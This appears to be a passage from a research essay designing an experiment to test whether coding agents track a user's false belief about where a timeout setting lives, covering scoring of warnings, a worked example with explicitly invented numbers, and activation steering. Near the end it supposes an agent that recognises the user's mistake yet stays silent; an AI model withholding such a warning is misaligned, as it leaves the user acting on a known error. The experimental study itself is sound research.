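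Changing one thing at a time would take 20 versions of the test: four histories for Mia, four for the README, ten conditions for sessions and memory, and two for permission. With 200 tasks in each, that is 4,000 runs. Testing every combination would take 16,000 runs.

### Edits, warnings and predictions

An automatic test would check whether the program now waits 60 seconds. Researchers would also compare which files the agent changed. An agent that expects Mia to open config.py might, for example, replace the old line there with a note pointing to settings.toml.

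A warning would count only if the agent told Mia the specific thing she had wrong, for example by writing "The timeout is no longer in config.py, so make tonight's change in settings.toml." "I changed settings.toml" wouldn't be enough, since the agent might write that to anyone. Mehtiyev and colleagues used a similarly strict standard for outdated instructions, and found that agents that had run into the problem identified it in only 21 of 133 final reports.

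To get the agent's prediction, researchers would save the session just before its first edit, ask in a copy which file Mia will open tonight, and then discard the copy. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) uses this method to test the memory of personal assistants. The copy is needed because asking in the original session before the edit might make the agent think about Mia for the first time. Asking at the end would be too late, because a warning from the agent would change what she believes. In the same copy, the researchers would ask which file the program loads, to check that the agent understands the code. They would also record whether the agent had opened the discussion of Omar's change, because if it hadn't, it may have no evidence about what Mia knows.

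Predictions and actions need separate scores because a model can be much better at one than the other. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same beliefs in two ways, by asking them what characters believed and by having them move people and objects around to give characters those beliefs. For false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well at both.

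Researchers could take cases from real sessions instead of writing them, but most would probably be too unclear to use. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tried to turn failures in teams of agents into questions about what another agent knew and what the first agent should have done. Only 39 of the 242 failures they examined met their criteria.

### What five kinds of agent would do

The table shows which file each kind of agent would expect Mia to open, with the right answer in each column heading. The last column compares how often the agent would warn her about her own mistake and about a mistake in the README.

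| How the agent works | Away, not told (config.py) | Approved the move (settings.toml) | Away, read the log (settings.toml) | Misinformed (limits.toml) | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal editing | Same guess | Same guess | Same guess | Same guess | None |
| Tracking only the code | settings.toml | settings.toml | settings.toml | settings.toml | None |
| Access rule | Either wrong file | settings.toml | Either wrong file | settings.toml | Only about Mia's mistake |
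| Detecting any outdated record | config.py | settings.toml | settings.toml | config.py or settings.toml | Equally often about both |
| Modelling the user | config.py | settings.toml | settings.toml | limits.toml | More often about Mia's mistake |

The edit alone would mainly show whether an agent can do the job, and would barely distinguish these agents. A literal editor might change whichever timeout it found first, but the other four would normally change settings.toml in every history.

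An agent that models Mia has an extra reason to warn her about her own mistake, because she is going to act on it tonight. If the README is wrong but Mia knows where the timeout is, the README's error won't affect her adjustment. But a conscientious agent might report every outdated document it finds, so equal numbers of warnings in the two cases would not show that it lacks a user model.

### A worked example with invented numbers

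Suppose an agent gives specific warnings in the following shares of tasks, with 200 tasks in each cell. All of these figures are invented.

| What may be out of date | Out of date | Up to date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's belief | 62% | 12% | 50 points |
| The README | 41% | 9% | 32 points |

The "up to date" column shows how often the agent gives an unnecessary warning. Subtracting it leaves the effect of the mistake. The difference of differences compares this effect for Mia and the README:

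D = (0.62 − 0.12) − (0.41 − 0.09) = 0.18

Mia's mistake therefore raises the warning rate by 18 percentage points more than the README's does. To find out how much of this could be chance, researchers would calculate the standard error from the share p in each cell and the number of tasks n:

SE = √( Σ p(1 − p) / n ) = √( (0.2356 + 0.1056 + 0.2419 + 0.0819) / 200 ) ≈ 0.058

The 95% confidence interval is about 1.96 standard errors on either side, or 7 to 29 points. It excludes zero, so the result counts against an agent that treats Mia as just another outdated record. With 200 tasks a cell, the true difference would have to be about 16 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. (The formula treats the cells as independent. If they all used the same 200 projects, comparing results project by project would usually give a smaller standard error.)

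The conclusion also depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale that Wellman's team used for children, the difference of differences is 0.53 with a standard error of 0.39, which could easily be chance. So researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. With 800 tasks per cell and the same percentages, the standard errors would halve and the difference would be significant on both scales.

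The comparison with the README doesn't rule out the access rule, because that rule also applies to Mia and not to documents. The change-log history tests the rule better. Suppose the agent warns Mia in 15% of the tasks in which she was away but read the log, which is 47 points lower than when nobody told her, with a standard error of about 4 points. An agent using the access rule would have warned her about equally often in both cases.

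If the agent also predicts limits.toml in 70% of the tasks in which Omar misinforms her, it can do more than choose between the old and current files.

### Changing the activations

As a last step, researchers could repeat the experiment with an agent whose model has public weights. They would record the model's activations just before the agent writes its final message, then calculate a steering direction from the difference between the activations in runs where Mia is wrong about the timeout and those in runs where she is right.

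Researchers would then add this direction in runs where Mia is right and subtract it in runs where she is wrong. If the agent uses this information, it should give unnecessary warnings in the first case and omit useful ones in the second, while its answer about which file the program loads should stay the same. If this pattern appears, but not with random directions of the same size, it would be good evidence that the agent uses such information without prompting, because nobody asks about Mia's belief during these runs.

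The researchers should also try a direction calculated from the README tasks. It may well work on Mia too, as the direction from photograph stories worked on belief stories in Sahin's experiment. But even if it does, that wouldn't rule out something more specific to Mia.

Asking about Omar as well, who knows where the timeout is, would be more informative. Like the cat and the cow in the experiment by Schidelko and Rakoczy, he and Mia have different beliefs about the same situation. Changing the agent's representation of Mia's belief should affect its prediction of what she will do, but not its prediction of what Omar will do.

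### What the results would support

The view that passing shows belief attribution would get the most support if the agent's predictions and warnings followed what Mia believed in all four histories. The evidence would be stronger still if Mia's notes helped the agent only with Mia, and if the activation intervention changed what the agent expected of her but not of Omar.

Simpler rules would better explain the results if the agent failed in one of the ways shown in the table. For example, it might expect Mia to be wrong after she had read the log, or never predict limits.toml. If the agent predicted correctly but gave no warnings, even when it had permission to stop, that would show that it can report her belief but not that it acts on it.

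Sceptics would have a stronger case if the agent's predictions, warnings and edits each fitted a different row of the table, and changed rows whenever the notes or instructions changed. No single account of the agent's beliefs would then fit the evidence. But if allowing the agent to stop led it to give specific warnings only when Mia was wrong, this would suggest that it had been able to recognise her mistake and had stayed silent out of obedience.

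Even a perfect score would not rule out one simpler explanation, the extended version of Povinelli's rule, in which the agent keeps a list of the last place each person saw the timeout or heard it was. Such a list gives the right answer in all four histories, distinguishes Mia from a README, and has separate entries for Mia, Priya and Omar. An activation intervention could change Mia's entry without changing Omar's. But the more the list had to include, such as whom Mia trusts, the more it would look like a record of what she believes.
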